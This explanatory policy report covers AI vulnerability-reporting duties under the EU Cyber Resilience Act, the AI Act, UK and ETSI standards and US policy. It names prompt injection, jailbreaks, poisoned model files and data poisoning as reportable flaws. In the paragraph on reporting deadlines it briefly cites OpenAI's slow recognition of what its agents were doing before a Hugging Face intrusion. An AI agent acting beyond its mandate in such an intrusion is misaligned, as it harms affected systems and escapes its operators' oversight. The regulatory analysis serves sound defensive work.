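The CRA is a general security law for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirmed that day. Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

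Suppose a company in Munich sells a desktop assistant that runs a language model on the customer's computer. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 it learns that attackers are using doctored model files to exploit a bug in the assistant's loader and take over customers' machines. It releases a patch on 20 March.

| Report | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | 9 a.m. on 2 March |
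| Description of the vulnerability and what users can do | 72 hours after learning of it | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | 3 April |

The company files once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, normally both ENISA and the national incident response team see the report immediately, and the team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The company must also tell affected users. The law firm CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaking the CRA's rules at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

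In 2023 dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that the 24-hour rule would give governments a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities, which they might misuse or leak. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, but that team still receives the report before a fix exists. The objection therefore partly applies to the final law, especially for companies that don't trust their own government.

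DIGITALEUROPE instead complains that short deadlines make companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. It prefers a single 72-hour deadline that starts only once the company has confirmed an incident. But the early warning requires very little, and starting the deadline at confirmation rewards companies for investigating slowly. OpenAI's delay in recognizing what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face intrusion shows this risk.

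The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection could qualify whether or not it gets a CVE ID, because the definition omits the CVE Program's test of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. Hijacking a stranger's email assistant would meet that test. Most jailbreaks of downloaded models fall outside the duty, even if they produce dangerous answers, because the people doing them own the computers the models run on.

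### Whether the CRA reaches open-weight models

It is unclear whether the CRA covers model weights published on their own. The CRA defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions in machine code or a programming language. A safetensors file holds only numbers, so on this reading it isn't software. A pickle file does contain instructions, so the argument that the CRA covers it is stronger. It would be odd if publishers could escape the CRA by choosing a file format, though safetensors is the safer of the two.

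The Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. In the draft, the Commission said it might address the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act in later guidance.

If weights count as software, the CRA applies only when the publisher supplies them commercially. A free download can be commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other services. Open-source software is exempt when its maker doesn't monetise it, but many open-weight models may not qualify as open source. The CRA's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. Developers often release weights without the training code, and Meta's Llama licences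 restrict some uses.

A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service might have duties under the CRA, while a university lab that publishes one for research almost certainly would not. Hugging Face would not become a distributor merely by hosting the files, because under the law, hosting on an open repository is not enough.

The answer is much clearer once somebody builds the model into a product. CMS explains that a business selling such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it uses an open model or another company's paid service. If the maker of helpdesk-7b sold a support program containing the model, it would be responsible for the whole program, including the weights that came from Alibaba. From December 2027 it would have to:

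- take care that components from other suppliers, including free ones, don't make the product insecure
- keep a bill of materials and have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure
- publish information about vulnerabilities once it has fixed them
- report a vulnerability in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix it has written

None of this explicitly requires a signature. The CRA's examples of due diligence include reviewing a component's update history and running security tests, and a company could reasonably add signature checks. The bill of materials need only cover the main software components, and customers have no right to see it. CMS expects companies to need an ML-BOM too in practice, but the CRA doesn't mention datasets, so it wouldn't guarantee that anyone could search for forum-qa.

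CMS also considers fine-tuning a strong sign of "substantial modification", which can turn a company that changes someone else's product into its manufacturer. This seems too broad as a general rule, because the legal test is whether the change affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or its intended purpose. A light fine-tune to change a chatbot's tone may affect neither.

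Hosted models are a harder case. The CRA excludes websites that don't support the functionality of a product, but it does cover a manufacturer's own servers when an app needs them to work. A chatbot on a website could therefore be outside the CRA while the same company's phone app brings the servers behind it inside. Even the website isn't certain to be exempt, because the European Commission's draft guidance counts offering standalone software for remote access as supplying it. (A separate EU directive on network security covers larger cloud companies.)

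Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties as "stewards". The PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts safetensors, may well be a steward. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. This duty doesn't appear to apply yet. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says the platform will serve stewards "once applicable", and the article that creates their duties takes effect with most of the law in December 2027.

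### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to resist attacks including data poisoning, model tampering and adversarial inputs. The Act's rules for these systems were due to apply to many of them from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. AI CERTs reports that a provisional deal in May gave stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027 and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

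A company may not have to do the security work twice. The CRA treats a high-risk product that meets the CRA's requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the company's declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. The amending law added another provision on CRA compliance, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

General-purpose models, such as Qwen and Claude, have separate rules that began to apply on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Every developer, including those of open models, must publish a summary of its training content. This is the closest thing to a legal duty of provenance, but the Commission's template requires only the names of large public datasets and a general description of smaller ones, with no hashes. LAION-5B would probably appear in the summary of an image model that relied on it,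 while a small collection like forum-qa could remain unnamed.

Even this does not cover quantized copies or most fine-tuned models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive, according to the European Commission. Developers must test these models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it causes actual harm, such as a death, major property damage or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has misused doesn't count,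 and it is arguable whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out the requirements of the EU's AI Act in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply. Signatories must submit a first report on a serious incident within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

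The code also helps outside researchers by requiring signatories to give some independent evaluators access to their models and forbidding retaliation against those who test in good faith. Signatories can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would increase a systemic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, although the NDAs in their jailbreak programs are much stricter. Those NDAs don't necessarily conflict with the code, because these rules cover selected evaluators and the exception would fit most jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Meta refused to sign the code, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

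### Guidance and voluntary standards

The UK code is more detailed than either EU law on how to document a model. Under the code, developers should record hashes and the source of any public training data, including the web address and the date they obtained it, so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning affected them. Supporters of provenance records give the same reason for keeping them. Developers should also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy under the code.

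ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, and it isn't one of the harmonised standards that create a presumption of compliance with the CRA.

NIST's July 2024 secure development profile for generative AI accepts either hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, so it is less dated than the UK code on this point. It also recommends tracking the origins of a model and its derivatives, and including model vulnerabilities in disclosure policies. CISA's January 2025 AI collaboration playbook describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and what the agency does with that information.

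ISO's two standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, also apply to AI software. Its standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, includes controls for recording data provenance and for letting outsiders report harm. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate mainly covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't establish that any particular model is signed or that its provenance record is accurate.

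Customers can make any of these documents binding by putting them in a contract. The CRA expressly lets public and private buyers set stricter requirements than its own. A large buyer could require signed models and change the required format at the next renewal, which is much easier than amending a law. But purchase contracts don't help people who download a model for free.

### The United States

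US federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats. It also directed agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies, through existing channels where possible. The plan didn't require developers to report anything.

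On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The order encourages developers to give the government early access to models but expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Yet ten days later the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. The government can therefore still compel US developers, who have little way of knowing beforehand what will lead it to do so.

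The order also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Its members include the heads of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Steptoe. The clearinghouse launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and collects reports of software vulnerabilities, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It can't order a company to fix anything, and at launch the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Its remit covers bugs in model servers but probably not jailbreaks.

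CISA's position has since become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency was missing from a new White House group on AI. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

Congress has considered going further. A 2024 House bill would have had NIST include AI vulnerabilities in its national database, and a Senate bill that year would also have created a database of AI incidents. Neither became law. Another bill on tracking AI flaws followed in June 2026 but has not passed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

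### Which duties apply to what

The table shows the position in December 2026. CRA duties marked "2027" apply from 11 December of that year.

| Norm | Required by | Recommended by | Where nothing applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | No text by name; the CRA requires products to protect programs and data against tampering (2027) | NIST's profile (hashes or signatures); the UK code and ETSI (hashes); CoSAI | Weights published non-commercially; no user or hub has to verify a signature |
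| Provenance | AI Act, a public summary of training content for general-purpose models; CRA, a bill of materials for products (2027) | G7 list, NIST's profile, the UK code, ETSI, ISO/IEC 42001 | Quantized copies and most fine-tuned models, unless somebody sells them in a product |
| Security bugs | CRA, reports of exploited vulnerabilities (now) and a disclosure policy (2027) | ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, NIST's profile, the UK code, ETSI, CISA's playbook | Bugs in free tools that nobody monetises, unless a steward or a product's manufacturer is responsible |
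| Wider flaws | AI Act, serious incidents with systemic-risk models; California's SB 53, critical safety incidents | The EU code of practice, ISO/IEC 42001, CISA's playbook | Most jailbreaks and harmful answers; no developer has to warn its competitors |

### Whether duties on sellers would change what publishers do

The EU places most duties on companies that sell products and spares volunteers and hubs. Whether this is enough depends on what those companies demand from their model suppliers. If a manufacturer has to answer for a model's security, it may accept only models that come with a signature, a list of datasets and a security contact. Publishers who want their models in commercial products would then have a reason to supply all three, and lawmakers wouldn't have to choose a format or pursue hobbyists. But manufacturers may instead complete the paperwork and keep downloading whatever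 models are popular. The argument for putting duties on the hubs would then be much stronger.

The CRA's start date makes this fairly easy to test. Researchers could record which of the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face have those three things now, then check again in late 2028, comparing models that companies often build into products sold in the EU with models that mostly hobbyists use. If only the first group improved, the law would probably be the cause. Similar progress in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a new default on Hugging Face.

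The worry about freezing a format can be tested too. If signatures made with today's OMS software still verify in two years, and hubs and other tools have adopted the same format, there will be much less reason to delay a mandate. If the format has changed so much that old signatures fail, those who advised against a mandate will have been right. Reporting duties carry less of this risk, because a report can be a short description that people can understand without particular software.

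For those duties, the most useful evidence will come from the notifications themselves. ENISA must prepare a report on trends by September 2028. It could report how many notifications involved AI products, how often a notification led another manufacturer to find the same flaw, and whether any unpatched vulnerability leaked from the system. If notifications often helped other manufacturers and nothing leaked, that would support extending the duty to all hosted models and perhaps to serious jailbreaks, whereas a leak would support the critics of the 24-hour rule.
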